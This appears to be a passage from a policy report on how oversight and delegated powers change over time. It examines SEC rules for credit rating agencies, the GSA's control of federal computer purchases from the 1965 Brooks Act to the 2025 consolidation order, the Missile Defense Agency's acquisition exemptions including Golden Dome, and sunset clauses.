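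The SEC has meanwhile been strict with one of the smallest agencies, Egan-Jones, which had 0.67% of outstanding ratings. In 2013 it barred the firm for 18 months from rating asset-backed and government securities as a recognised agency. The Risk.net article *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC* describes this as the first time any agency had lost its recognised status. Egan-Jones applied to register in both categories again, but the SEC declined on 12 August 2026. The decision left the firm's other registrations in place, according to Egan-Jones (2026).

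In March 2026 the SEC (2026) also refused the firm an exemption from a conflict-of-interest rule, which bars an agency from issuing a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous financial year. The rule makes sense, since an agency that depends on one client may be afraid to displease it, and legislators deciding how to pay AI auditors could consider a similar limit. But such a limit can also protect the largest firms from competition, because an agency with $40 million in revenue reaches it at $4 million from one client, while an agency with $4 billion can accept almost $400 million.

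### No substitute, or industry influence

Ratings may have survived in some rules because regulators had nothing better, or because the industry protected their use. Comparing banks with insurers helps test the first explanation, because Congress's order covered bank regulators but not insurance regulators.

| | Regulators had another measure | Regulators had no good measure |
|---|---|---|
| Congress ordered removal | Banks' mortgage securities: a formula replaced ratings | Banks' corporate bonds: a single risk level replaced ratings |
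| No order from Congress | Insurers' mortgage securities: outside models replaced ratings | Insurers' other bonds: ratings stayed |

Regulators kept using ratings only where Congress had not ordered them to stop and they had no good alternative. The NAIC hired PIMCO before Dodd-Frank became law, so a regulator may give up ratings voluntarily when it can buy a replacement. Congress could force regulators to give up ratings without a replacement, but for corporate bonds this led to a cruder rule.

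Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and insurers' interests may explain part of the pattern. Mass downgrades would have raised the capital insurers needed for mortgage securities, so they had a reason to welcome a different measure. They have no such reason to give up ratings on their other bonds while they can choose which agency to hire.

There is less evidence that the rating agencies protected their own legal role. Moody's told the SEC in 2003 that agencies could continue to serve investors even if regulators stopped using ratings. Moody's was well known and risked little by saying this, since customers such as CalPERS would keep asking for its ratings. The DBRS study suggests that regulatory recognition is worth more to a small agency that few investors know.

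The firms that use ratings have a more obvious interest in keeping them in the rules. A higher rating on its investments can lower an insurer's capital requirement, so an insurer may want a generous rating as much as any issuer does. Egan-Jones (2026) argues that its own model, in which investors pay for most of its ratings, involves fewer conflicts than charging issuers. That is plausible when the investor is a pension fund that only wants to avoid losses, but less so when it is an insurer.

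The agencies do have one protection that looks like the work of lobbyists, a federal law that forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. There is also a good reason for the law, since a government that could dictate ratings could improve the grades on its own debt. But the SEC can therefore check only whether an agency follows its procedures, not whether its ratings are any good, and an agency that faithfully followed a bad method would pass that check. In 2013 SEC examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, Carrier Management (2013) reported. Examiners later criticised a small agency for rewarding analysts who produced ratings quickly, regardless of quality.

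## Central control of US government computer purchases

In 1996 Congress ended the General Services Administration's (GSA) control over government computer purchases, which had lasted about thirty years. GSA buys goods and manages buildings for other federal agencies. Ending its control was easier than removing credit ratings from federal rules, which left some regulators without a good replacement. By 1996 the agencies had their own buying staff and wanted to buy computers without GSA's approval. In 2025 President Trump began giving GSA broader power over purchasing than it had lost in 1996.

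### Why Congress centralised the purchases

Before 1965, each agency bought or rented its own computers without considering what other agencies needed or already had. Programs and tapes made for one manufacturer's machines often did not work on another's. *The Brooks Acts* (Traaen, 1995) reports that 500,000 hours of computer time went unused because overloaded agencies could not move their work to idle machines elsewhere. Traaen, a US Navy supply officer, wanted Congress to repeal the law that followed but accepted that the original problem was real.

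IBM, then the largest computer maker, generally opposed common standards because compatible machines would have helped its competitors. The federal government was the only customer large enough to push for such standards. Some people also feared that IBM would corner the federal market, according to Route Fifty's *Has anything changed now that Brooks Act is defunct?*, a column by a federal computer manager.

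Separate purchasing could also lead agencies to rent computers that the government should have bought. Suppose a computer costs $1 million to buy or $300,000 a year to rent. An agency that needs it for three years will rent it for $900,000. If a second agency then rents the same machine for another three years, the government will have paid $1.8 million for a computer it could have bought for $1 million.

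The Brooks Act of 1965, named after its sponsor, Texas Democrat Jack Brooks, gave the General Services Administration (GSA) sole authority to buy general-purpose computers for the government. Congress expected GSA to obtain volume discounts, help agencies share machines and keep an inventory of them. The National Bureau of Standards was to develop common standards, and the White House's budget office kept control of policy.

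Two provisions weakened GSA's control from the start. GSA could not interfere with an agency's decision about which computers the agency needed. Congress also let GSA delegate its buying power back to the agencies, as a way to introduce central purchasing gradually. Delegation then became the normal way to buy a computer, and GSA spent much of its time giving other agencies permission to buy their own.

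### How an agency bought a computer

By the early 1990s, a purchase went through up to six steps.

1. The agency decided what it needed and planned the purchase.
2. If the price was below a set threshold, the agency could go ahead under a general permission. Above the threshold, it had to ask GSA for a "delegation of procurement authority".
3. GSA reviewed the plan, in particular whether the agency would get suppliers to compete. If GSA did not respond within 30 days, the agency had its permission automatically.
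4. GSA granted the authority, sometimes with conditions. The agency had to come back for an amendment if the purchase outgrew them.
5. The agency invited bids and chose a supplier.
6. A losing bidder could protest to GSA's Board of Contract Appeals, which could review any decision that allegedly broke procurement law.

The Warner Amendment of 1981 exempted computers for intelligence, military command and weapons, which reduced GSA's power over its largest customer, the Department of Defense. Congress added the protest board's role in 1984, and in 1986 it extended GSA's authority to software, support services and communications.

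The threshold had reached $100 million by early 1996, when only a few dozen purchases a year exceeded it, according to Route Fifty's *Without IT Service, agencies are left to their own devices*. It must have been much lower a few years earlier, because in the year before a 1994 Senate report, GSA approved 716 requests worth almost $20 billion, an average of about $28 million each.

### What had gone wrong by 1994

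Senator William Cohen, a Maine Republican, released that Senate report, *Computer Chaos: Billions Wasted Buying Federal Computer Systems*, on 12 October 1994, according to Nextgov's *Is government 'computer chaos' over?* (1999). Tech Monitor reported at the time that the government was spending more than $25 billion a year on computers and related purchases. Cohen's investigators found that buying a computer took two years on average, while the technology changed every 18 months. A machine that matched its original specification would be more than a generation old when the agency bought it.

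GSA's review accounted for little of that delay. GSA said the average review took 18.4 days, or about 2.5% of two years. Complex cases took six to eight weeks, still less than 8%. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in 1986 that military purchases exempt from the Brooks Act took about as long as purchases that needed GSA's permission. Traaen replies that the Act had produced a mass of regulations that would disappear only with the Act. That may be true, but it does not explain why the exempt purchases were no faster.

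Protests are a more likely cause of some of the delay. Suppose a losing bidder would make a $10 million profit if it overturned the decision, has a 5% chance of doing so, and would spend $200,000 on the case. Its average gain from protesting would be $500,000, more than the $200,000 it would spend, so it will protest even though it will probably lose and the agency will have to wait. The 1986 comparison provides little evidence about this problem because the board had only recently begun hearing such cases.

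The stronger criticism is that GSA's review accomplished very little. In the year that GSA approved 716 requests, it rejected 84, worth $1.4 billion. Cohen's investigators found that most rejections were not for substantive reasons, and that in almost all cases the agency had filed the wrong form and the purchase was only delayed. The Section 800 panel, which reviewed defence procurement law, thought the automatic approval after 30 days was perhaps the best evidence that the process had "no substantive value".

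GSA also had no control over the stage at which many projects went wrong. In 1995 Cohen said the Pentagon could save more than $4 billion over five years by changing how it processed travel vouchers, according to a Senate Governmental Affairs Committee document. Buying computers to automate the existing process would not achieve those savings. GSA could check whether the Pentagon was buying a system competitively, but could not tell it that it was planning to buy the wrong one. Cohen's report recommended replacing the delegation process with oversight of early planning, according to Nextgov's *Computer Chaos 8 Recommendations* (2005).

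In its defence, GSA claimed that the Act had saved more than $26 billion since 1965. That is less than $1 billion a year, and Traaen points out that nobody had subtracted the cost of making staff use outdated machines. The Section 800 panel found that agencies running their own large contracts often got better volume discounts than GSA did. It also saw little remaining benefit in sharing old equipment, since new computers had become cheap and old ones were expensive to maintain.

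GSA could have been tougher. GAO testified that by early 1995 GSA had suspended buying authority for $6.8 billion of new systems and put another $7 billion on a watch list. These suspensions came after Cohen's report, when GSA already had reason to worry about its future. They suggest that some of its earlier leniency was a choice, although Cohen's investigators found that it lacked the staff to do its job.

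### Why the power lasted thirty years

Brooks, who had written the law and chaired the House Government Operations Committee, fought early attempts to reorganise GSA and give agencies more freedom to buy. Only legislation could remove GSA's authority, so a powerful and determined opponent of change could do much to preserve it.

Suppliers also had reasons to support the Act. Frank McDonough, a senior GSA official at the time, recalled that "industry liked the Brooks Act, agencies did not" (Nextgov's *Clinger-Cohen and the end of the Brooks Act*). The Act let new firms compete for federal business, and the protest board gave losing bidders a second chance at each contract. One of the Act's defenders, Bob Doman, pointed to Japan, where three companies had more than 90% of the market for government computer services. Traaen blamed Japan's heavy regulation for that. The two countries differ in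 too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence either way.

As GSA used less of its authority under the Act, agencies had less reason to fight the Act, which made that authority easier for GSA to keep. The Warner Amendment had exempted the military's most urgent purchases from the Act. After complaints that GSA was delaying the Department of Defense, GSA introduced the 30-day rule. Higher thresholds also let agencies make more purchases without asking GSA.

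The agencies could also blame GSA when their projects failed. As the Act was ending, GSA officials warned that agencies would lose this excuse and would have to deliver working systems themselves. An agency might therefore find GSA's approval process useful even while complaining about it, much as a politician may benefit from delegating an unpopular decision.

### The repeal of 1996

By the 1990s, the original case for central control had weakened. The government no longer dominated demand for computers, IBM no longer dominated supply, and manufacturers were following standards set by the market. Agencies had also become better able to manage without GSA. A 1980 law had required each agency to appoint a senior official for information management, and by the mid-1990s virtually every agency had an office that defined its needs, ran its purchases and installed its systems.

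GSA's practice of delegating also made its control easier to end. Agency staff had been inviting bids and choosing suppliers all along, so Congress only had to remove the requirement to ask GSA for permission and did not need to find or train anyone to replace it.

Brooks lost his seat in November 1994, in the election that gave Republicans control of Congress. Cohen had been in the minority when he published his report a month earlier, but his party could now pass the law he wanted. He worked with William Clinger, the leading advocate of procurement reform in the House. President Clinton's White House also backed the plan, since its own reform programme had called for rethinking all forms of oversight.

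Even a statute that prevents others from taking away an agency's power cannot easily make the agency use it. GSA had opposed any reduction in its role, but in December 1995, while the Brooks Act was still in force, its head, Roger Johnson, began breaking up the office that oversaw computer purchases and moved most of its oversight staff to running GSA's own systems. With the threshold at $100 million, GSA had also cut the number of purchases needing individual approval from about 800 a year to a few dozen.

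Cohen's plan went through Congress as an addition to the annual defence bill, so opponents would have had to reject the whole bill to stop it. This also meant the plan could be held up by unrelated disputes, and Clinton vetoed the first version of the bill because of one about Pentagon spending. In February 1996 he signed a second version, which included the Information Technology Management Reform Act, now better known as the Clinger-Cohen Act.

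The repeal came 15 months after Brooks lost his seat, and his defeat probably made it earlier and more complete. After the election, the debate in Washington shifted from whether to reduce GSA's role to whether to end it. But Brooks might have lost the argument even if he had stayed in Congress, because the computer market had changed, Cohen's report had just appeared and the White House wanted reform.

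The new law took effect on 8 August 1996. GSA (1996) told agencies that its permissions would end at midnight the night before, so that no agency would lack legal authority to buy. Existing contracts stayed in force. The repeal affected each of GSA's powers differently.

| GSA's power | What happened to it in 1996 |
|---|---|
| Approving agencies' computer purchases | Ended, and agencies could buy on their own authority |
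| Reviewing how agencies managed their computers | GSA's reviews ended, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) became responsible for evaluating results |
| Deciding bidders' protests about computers | Ended, and GAO now decides most protests |
| Setting telecommunications standards | Moved to the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Running a telecommunications programme that agencies had to use | Kept |

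The reform had mixed results. Kelman (2005) wrote in *Are we better off now?* that agencies had become clearly better at buying standard computers and software, but that large programmes still had problems. He ran federal procurement policy when Congress passed the reform, so his admission about large programmes is more credible than his praise. Paul Brubaker, who helped draft the law while on Cohen's staff, complained in *'Computer Chaos' at 20* (2014) that the government had failed to use the tools the law provided. Both accounts fit the view that GSA's approvals were a nuisance for simple purchases but had never been the main obstacle to complex ones.

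### Purchasing returns to GSA

The Clinger-Cohen Act also allowed a return to central control. In 1996, a lawyer pointed out in the trade newspaper GCN that the act let OMB take away an agency's power to buy computers by naming an "executive agent" to do its contracting. The Washington Times (2025) reported that President Trump ordered OMB in March 2025 to make the head of GSA the executive agent for all government-wide computer contracts.

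This was one part of Executive Order 14240, which covers far more than computers. The White House's *Eliminating Waste and Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Consolidating Procurement* (2025) put federal spending on common goods and services, from office supplies to travel, at about $490 billion a year. Agencies had 60 days to propose which of these purchases GSA should make for them, and GSA had 90 days to produce a plan.

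There is a good case for buying more computers centrally. GAO found in 2016 that agencies were buying hundreds of different types of computer, although five standard configurations could meet nearly 80% of their needs. Leading companies save 10% to 20% of their purchasing costs by coordinating what they buy, according to GAO's *Government Contracting* (2025). If the government did the same with all its common purchases, it would save at least $49 billion a year.

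GSA was poorly prepared for the job. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) estimated that the agency would have to expand its buying operations to 20 times their current level, just after losing more than 300 contracting staff. OMB had noted that a little under 20% of common spending already went through GSA, so a fivefold increase would seem to be enough. The figures probably differ because other agencies' staff place many of the orders on GSA's contracts, and GSA would now have to place those orders itself.

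GSA planned to start with the Office of Personnel Management, the Small Business Administration, the Department of Education, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development. It set up a central buying office, which was also meant to manage large computer contracts run by NASA and the National Institutes of Health, according to ExecutiveGov. To transfer its contracts, an agency lists them and sends GSA the files, and nobody can change or add to the contracts until the transfer is complete (PubKGroup).

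By late 2026 the government had changed GSA's organisation and responsibilities, but it remains unclear how much of the $490 billion in purchases has moved to the agency. *FAS Undergoes Restructuring to Optimize Acquisition Workforce, Advance Procurement Consolidation* (Smith, 2026) reports that GSA reorganised its acquisition service around consolidation in the spring, while existing programmes and contracts continued as before. In November 2026, when GSA named a new acquisition chief, MeriTalk (2026) still described consolidation as something the agency was pursuing. GSA's formal deadline for centralising procurement is 30 September 2027.

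The savings are also uncertain. GSA's best-known result comes from OneGov, a programme that negotiates government-wide prices with software companies, including suppliers of AI. Its deputy head claimed savings of $1.18 billion in July 2026, as reported in MeriTalk's *GSA Seeks to Expand OneGov Beyond Software Purchases*. A month later the figure had passed $1.6 billion, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026). Even if correct, that is about 0.3% of one year's common spending.

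A discount can look like a saving even when the government spends as much as before. Suppose an agency would have bought 1,000 software licences at $100 each, but GSA negotiates a price of $10 and the agency buys 10,000. The agency still spends $100,000, though the extra licences may be useful. Multiplying the $90 discount by 10,000 licences would nonetheless give a reported saving of $900,000. GSA's inspector general planned to examine whether OneGov measures its savings accurately (MeriTalk).

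GSA has claimed another $20.2 million a year from making contractors report the prices agencies pay, according to FedScoop's *GSA fully launches transactional data reporting*. But the inspector general had found in August 2025 that more than 72% of the reported sales data was unusable. The office also found that some contractors were waiting up to five months for GSA to process changes to their contracts. Those waits were much longer than the reviews agencies complained about in the 1990s, and they occurred before GSA had taken on most of the new work.

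Agencies may have become more cautious. They made fewer new awards in fiscal year 2025 and spent more on existing contracts, while the average new order on government-wide contracts rose from $394,000 to $429,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026). Larger orders could lead to lower prices, but these figures do not show whether they did.

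### One reversal within a longer cycle

Some people see the 2025 order as the latest in a long series of attempts to centralise federal purchasing. Federalytics, in *Should GSA Exist?*, a blog post hostile to the agency, argues that governments have made such attempts for 230 years and that each has failed, been rolled back or driven agencies to work around it. GSA's acting acquisition chief instead presents consolidation as a return to the mission that the Hoover Commission, a review of government organisation, set out for GSA in 1949, according to Wakeman (2026), in *GSA’s centralization push is a return to its roots*.

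Computer purchases show something like a cycle. Agencies buying separately in the 1960s ended up with incompatible machines, so Congress centralised purchasing. It ended central approval in 1996 because of the delays and paperwork. Agencies then signed duplicate contracts and bought hundreds of types of computer, and OMB began coordinating purchases again in 2014, more than a decade before Trump's order. Each arrangement caused visible problems that made the other look better. But two rounds of centralisation are too few to show that the pattern will continue, and the change in the computer market explains the repeal at least as well as the cycle does.

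The repeal was still a real reversal, because GSA lost its power to approve computer purchases in law and in practice, and agencies bought computers without its permission for almost 29 years. The 2025 order also differs from the Brooks Act, under which GSA mostly let other agencies do their own buying. The order aims to have GSA do the buying itself, for many more kinds of goods.

The new power should be legally easier to withdraw, because a future president could revoke the order without asking Congress. In practice it could be harder, because agencies were ready to take over in 1996 only because they had never stopped buying their own computers. If GSA absorbs their contracts and their buyers move or leave, the agencies may have no one left to do the work if a president wants to return it in ten years.

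## The US Missile Defense Agency's purchasing freedoms

The Missile Defense Agency (MDA), the part of the US Defense Department that develops and buys weapons for shooting down missiles, got its purchasing freedoms in 2002 from a memo that a defence secretary could have cancelled. MDA has repeatedly missed its yearly goals for deliveries and tests, but it has kept many of these freedoms, and Congress has made them harder to take away. By contrast, Congress ended the General Services Administration's power over computer purchases, even though that power rested on a statute.

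### What MDA could skip

Large US weapons programmes normally pass a series of checks by people outside the programme. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld released MDA from several of them on 2 January 2002. Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002) described the exemptions at the time, and GAO's *Missile Defense* (2021) lists rules that MDA could put off. (GAO is now called the Government Accountability Office.)

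| Step | Usual rule | MDA from 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Military commanders specify in detail what the weapon must do | MDA and the commanders used a separate process, and MDA settled some requirements itself |
| Cost estimate | Someone independent estimates the weapon's lifetime cost before development and again before production | MDA could put this off |
| Milestones | A senior official decides whether the programme may enter each new phase | MDA's director decided |
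| Baseline | A higher official must approve changes to the planned cost and schedule | MDA could make changes without that approval |
| Reports | Congress receives detailed status reports and notice of large rises in unit cost | MDA could put these off |
| Testing | The Pentagon's test office oversees the tests | The office did not oversee many of MDA's tests |

Rumsfeld wanted decisions made as quickly as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *BMDO Renamed 'Missile Defense Agency'*. He also thought an imperfect defence was worth having, and remarked that people would not be flying if everything had to be perfect before use. Programmes normally have to meet requirements that commanders wrote years earlier, but Rumsfeld's approach let MDA deploy whatever worked and improve it later. The watchdog group POGO objected early on, in *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, that MDA was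 circumventing testing and accountability.

Each weapon was supposed to lose its exemptions once it was mature enough for the Army, Navy or Air Force to take over. The services did take over some weapons, including a version of the Patriot interceptor. But by 2021 most of the systems still with MDA had at least reached production, and Congress and the Pentagon were still considering whether to transfer them.

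### The audit record

Since 2002, Congress has ordered GAO to compare MDA's results with its goals every year, rather than relying on the agency to report on itself. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2023) gives six years of figures for flight tests, in which MDA launches real missiles or tracks real targets.

| Fiscal year | Flight tests planned | Flight tests conducted | Share conducted |
|---|---|---|---|
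| 2017 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 2018 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 2019 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 2020 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 2021 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 2022 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Total | 57 | 31 | 54% |

Covid restrictions disrupted testing in 2020, but MDA had done no better in 2019. Some tests also went ahead but failed. Of the nine flight tests planned for 2022, five met their objectives, and other organisations led four of those five. Some failures were not MDA's fault. In a 2020 test with the Army, two interceptors that the Army was responsible for missed their target because the disk used to update them lacked part of the software. MDA's part of the test worked.

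MDA's deliveries improved over the same period. In fiscal year 2020, it delivered 82 of 132 planned interceptors, or 62%. In fiscal year 2022, it delivered 109 of 125, or 87%, along with 30 that were overdue from earlier years.

These percentages partly measure how ambitious MDA's plans were. An agency that conducts six of ten planned tests looks worse than one that conducts all five it planned, although the first has learned more. An outside research institute reviewed MDA's test planning in 2022 and made six recommendations for a more realistic schedule. By 2023, MDA said it had acted on three of them.

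Late tests also have practical consequences. MDA was building a large radar in Alaska to help interceptors tell warheads from decoys. After one test failed to meet its objectives and another was delayed by a year, GAO warned that MDA would accept the radar from its contractor before fully checking that it met some of its performance requirements.

MDA's costs are harder to judge than its test results. A 2008 law required the agency to set baselines for the cost, schedule and performance of each major system, and it first reported them to Congress in 2010. In 2013, GAO recommended that MDA keep the baselines stable so that auditors could compare one year with another. In 2021, GAO still found these comparisons difficult and sometimes impossible. MDA replied that its reports contained enough information.

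Suppose MDA sets a baseline of $2 billion for developing an interceptor, replaces it with one of $2.8 billion three years later, and spends $3 billion in the end. The programme is 50% over its first baseline but only 7% over its latest one. An auditor who cannot trace the changes may see only the 7% overrun.

### The Redesigned Kill Vehicle

MDA's most damaging recent failure was the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, which the Defense Department cancelled in 2019. A kill vehicle is the part of an interceptor that separates from its rocket and destroys a warhead by hitting it. MDA had been developing the new one to replace three older versions, which in 2020 were still on all 44 interceptors that defended US territory against long-range missiles.

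The RKV's costs had more than tripled by then, according to *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*, Defense Daily's report on GAO's 2020 review. GAO found that experts inside and outside the programme had repeatedly warned about its performance problems, and that MDA and its contractors had not dealt with the risks adequately. Those problems later led to the programme's cancellation.

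The people running the programme therefore had the information they needed. Under the rules at the time, MDA's own director decided whether a programme could enter its next phase, so outsiders who raised concerns had no scheduled chance to stop it. An outside official with that power might have acted sooner, but this is hard to prove because officials elsewhere in the Pentagon also let programmes continue after warnings.

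The Next Generation Interceptor, which replaces the cancelled device, suggests that outside reviews do not remove the pressure to hurry. Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reports that MDA planned to overlap design and production to speed up flight tests, although GAO already considered the schedule optimistic. MDA was aiming for 2028, and Congress wanted the interceptor even earlier. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) also found that MDA was testing the weapon with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it. By then, outside reviews had applied to MDA's larger programmes for almost four years.

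### Outside reviews, and Congress's response

The Pentagon began studying MDA's purchasing methods in 2019, and in March 2020 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, David Norquist, signed a memo that narrowed the agency's freedoms. Under the memo, an under secretary, instead of MDA's director, would decide whether certain programmes could move to their next phase. The memo also required outsiders to estimate costs and assess technical risks earlier in development.

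GAO concluded in 2021 that most of the changes matched its earlier recommendations. MDA's director welcomed them, saying they would put the agency's programmes on more solid ground, according to Defense News' *New Pentagon directive will put programs on more solid ground* (2020). His praise is weak evidence of what MDA thought, because he could hardly attack an order from the department's second-highest official. The agency also said it already followed some of the new practices.

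Congress was less enthusiastic, and in a 2019 law it had already restricted the Pentagon's ability to change MDA's special process. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires the defence secretary to consult senior officials (including MDA's own director), report to Congress and then wait 120 days before changing the process. The secretary must also certify that the changes will not "degrade the unique special acquisition authorities" of the agency. This makes it easier to expand MDA's freedom than to reduce it, since a reduction might not meet that condition.

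The changes in Norquist's memo were also temporary and would lapse unless the department wrote them into MDA's permanent charter. The Pentagon extended the deadline several times while it worked on the charter. In December 2023 Congress ordered the department to cancel the memo by the end of May 2024 and replace it with rules that balanced continued oversight with "greater flexibility and agility" for MDA. Inside Defense called the memo controversial and said it had curtailed the agency's autonomy.

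The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Missile Defense System Acquisition Policy* (2025), took effect on 25 April 2025, almost eleven months late. It cancelled Rumsfeld's and Norquist's memos but kept parts of each.

| Kind of programme | Who approves technology development | Who approves product development | Who approves production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware above a cost threshold, or of special interest | MDA's director | An under secretary | An under secretary |
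| Other hardware | MDA's director | MDA's director | MDA's director |
| Software, prototypes and limited deployments | MDA's director | MDA's director | No such decision |

The under secretary may hand decisions on the largest programmes back to MDA's director. Those programmes also need independent assessments of cost and technical risk. But the Pentagon's cost office can delegate the cost estimate to MDA, which would then be judging its own programme, and officials can delegate or waive the risk assessment. MDA remains exempt from most of the normal requirements process.

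MDA therefore kept its purchasing power, with tighter controls on its most expensive weapons. Most of the agency's freedoms still come from Pentagon directives rather than statute. But a defence secretary can no longer cancel them by memo alone, because Congress has passed a law requiring a set procedure first.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile shield, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States from hypersonic and cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones. That July the Defense Department put General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force in charge. He reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. *Guetlein given direct line to deputy secretary* (Sherman, 2025) describes this as unusual because it bypasses the traditional reporting chain. In April 2026 a speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing told Guetlein that he had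 "been granted extraordinary authorities" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

It is not publicly clear how far those authorities go. Guetlein has said he can draw resources from across the military, according to SpaceNews' *Guetlein defends Golden Dome secrecy, says industry is well informed despite criticism*. A bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to improve the missile defense capabilities of the United States* would give the programme's manager control over milestones, contracts, hiring and secrecy classifications, and exempt the post from the normal requirements process. Guetlein may hold fewer powers than the bill's sponsors wanted him to have.

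Congress paid for much of the early work on Golden Dome before it knew what it was buying. Six months after Congress provided $23 billion, the Pentagon still had not fully explained how it would spend the money, according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion, but lawmakers still don’t know* (2026). Members of the defence budget committees said they had been unable to oversee the programme. Their 2026 spending bill nonetheless included another $13.4 billion, of which $9.6 billion was for MDA's programmes. It also required a spending plan within 60 days, a test plan and quarterly updates, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*. The annual defence policy act required a yearly report on the system's design, schedule and cost, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* notes.

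Golden Dome has the same problem with baselines as MDA, on a larger scale. In March 2026 Guetlein raised the official cost estimate from $175 billion to $185 billion to pay for faster work on space-based systems. A month later, officials said the programme was within budget (Edwards (2026), *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost at $1.2 trillion, more than six times as much. Guetlein replied that the CBO's estimate used outdated costs and did not reflect current plans, but the programme's defenders declined to explain the difference in detail, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026). He may be right, but outsiders cannot check without knowing the current plans.

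The Pentagon has since given other weapons programmes managers who report directly to the deputy secretary. It did so for four of the Air Force's largest programmes in late 2025, and for drones and other unmanned systems the following year. Some of the generals in these posts say they do not intend the change to be permanent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Acquisition Czars Say They’re Not Trying to Blow Up the System*. The deferrals MDA received in 2002 were also supposed to end as each weapon matured.

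### Why MDA kept its freedoms

The difficulty of switching to another arrangement helps explain why the FAA never withdrew Boeing's general authorisation, but it matters much less for MDA. The Pentagon could end MDA's exemptions without changing the weapons the agency develops or the staff who develop them. The Pentagon would only need people to review the work, and it already had a cost office and senior officials who reviewed other programmes.

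Urgency is a better explanation, though it explains the original grant of powers better than their survival. Powers granted in a crisis can outlast it, as Higgs argued, but in this case the threat also continued. North Korea kept developing missiles that could reach the United States, and Russia and China developed hypersonic weapons. When Congress ordered more flexibility in 2023, its stated reason was to meet the military's needs rapidly. The 2025 rules partly fit this explanation, because they leave MDA free at the start of a project and add checks when the largest projects become expensive. But urgency does little to justify stopping auditors from tracing a programme's original cost, since keeping a stable baseline would hardly delay a launch.

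Secrecy does little to explain why MDA kept its purchasing freedoms before Golden Dome, since GAO published the agency's missed goals for two decades and Congress protected those freedoms anyway. But secrecy has been a real obstacle to overseeing Golden Dome. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Pentagon forbade officials to talk about the programme in 2025. Guetlein argues that some details would help adversaries, which is reasonable for a weapon's weaknesses but less so for a spending plan that members of Congress could read in private.

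Contractors and the congressional districts where they work had an obvious interest in MDA's budget, which was $10.4 billion in fiscal year 2022. But they would have much the same interest if MDA bought its weapons under the normal rules, so the size of the budget alone doesn't show that they protected the exemptions. Showing that would require evidence that contractors lobbied specifically for the exemptions, or that legislators from those districts defended the exemptions more than other legislators did.

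It is also hard to prove that the freedoms did harm, because no comparable missile defence programme followed the normal rules. Ordinary weapons programmes often do badly too. In 2025 GAO reported that the estimated costs of 30 major programmes had risen by a combined $49.3 billion since its previous assessment, partly because of inflation. MDA's defenders can therefore argue that the normal process would also have caused delays. The comparison may become even harder, because the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* would give programme leaders throughout the department more power to move money and adjust their weapons.

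MDA conducted 13 of its 20 planned flight tests in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, and 13 of 20 again in 2021 and 2022, after the 2020 memo took effect. By this rough comparison, the outside reviews evidently did not improve its testing within two years. But they were mainly supposed to catch bad designs and unrealistic costs before production, and any such benefit would take longer to appear.

The best explanation is that Congress valued speed more than control. It had the audits and knew about the Redesigned Kill Vehicle. The Pentagon had already added the outside reviews that GAO favoured, and Congress responded by ordering it to give MDA more flexibility.

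### Whether the freedoms brought defences sooner

GAO accepts that the exemptions let MDA deploy equipment faster. By March 2023, MDA had delivered five successive sets of missile defences, including an initial ability to defend the United States and its European allies. In November 2020, a month before Congress's deadline, it tested a ship-launched interceptor against an intercontinental missile target. According to preliminary reports, the test succeeded.

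But some of those deliveries included less than MDA had promised, and in certain cases had undergone too little testing to show that they worked against the expected threats. Part of the gain in speed therefore came from delivering less or checking less. Rumsfeld could answer that a partial defence is better than none, which is true if commanders know its limits. If they overestimate it, they may fire too few interceptors. Suppose they believe that each interceptor has an independent 50% chance of hitting its target. They would expect four interceptors to have a 94% chance of stopping a missile, but if the true figure for each is 25%, the combined chance is only 68%.

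Skipping reviews can also waste time. Suppose a weapon takes six years to develop without outside reviews and seven with them. Without reviews, MDA might have to abandon the design after four years and start again, while the reviews would prevent this. Skipping them then saves time on average only if the chance of starting again is below 25%. MDA had to start again after the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, and in 2024 it expected to deploy the replacement no earlier than 2028.

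## Oversight powers that expire unless renewed

The Pentagon's 2020 memo tightening control of the Missile Defense Agency had an expiry date, which officials postponed several times. Legislatures sometimes limit the powers they delegate in a similar way, with a sunset clause that ends a power on a set date unless they renew it. Supporters must then assemble a majority to keep the power, whereas without the clause opponents would have to assemble one to end it.

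The table applies this to the House, the Senate and the president, the three veto players in the earlier model.

| Who wants the power to continue | Power with no expiry date | Power about to expire |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Continues | Continues |
| Two of the three | Continues | Ends |
| One of the three | Continues | Ends |
| None | Ends | Ends |

Any one of the three can keep a permanent power in place by refusing to repeal it, or end an expiring power by refusing to renew it.

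Repeated deadlines increase the risk that a power will lapse. If each of the three has an independent 90% chance of supporting a power whenever it comes up for renewal, the power has a 73% chance of being renewed once and a 28% chance of being renewed four times in a row. A permanent power with the same support would have a better than 99% chance of surviving all four occasions. These figures exaggerate the danger because politicians bargain, but even a popular power can eventually lapse.

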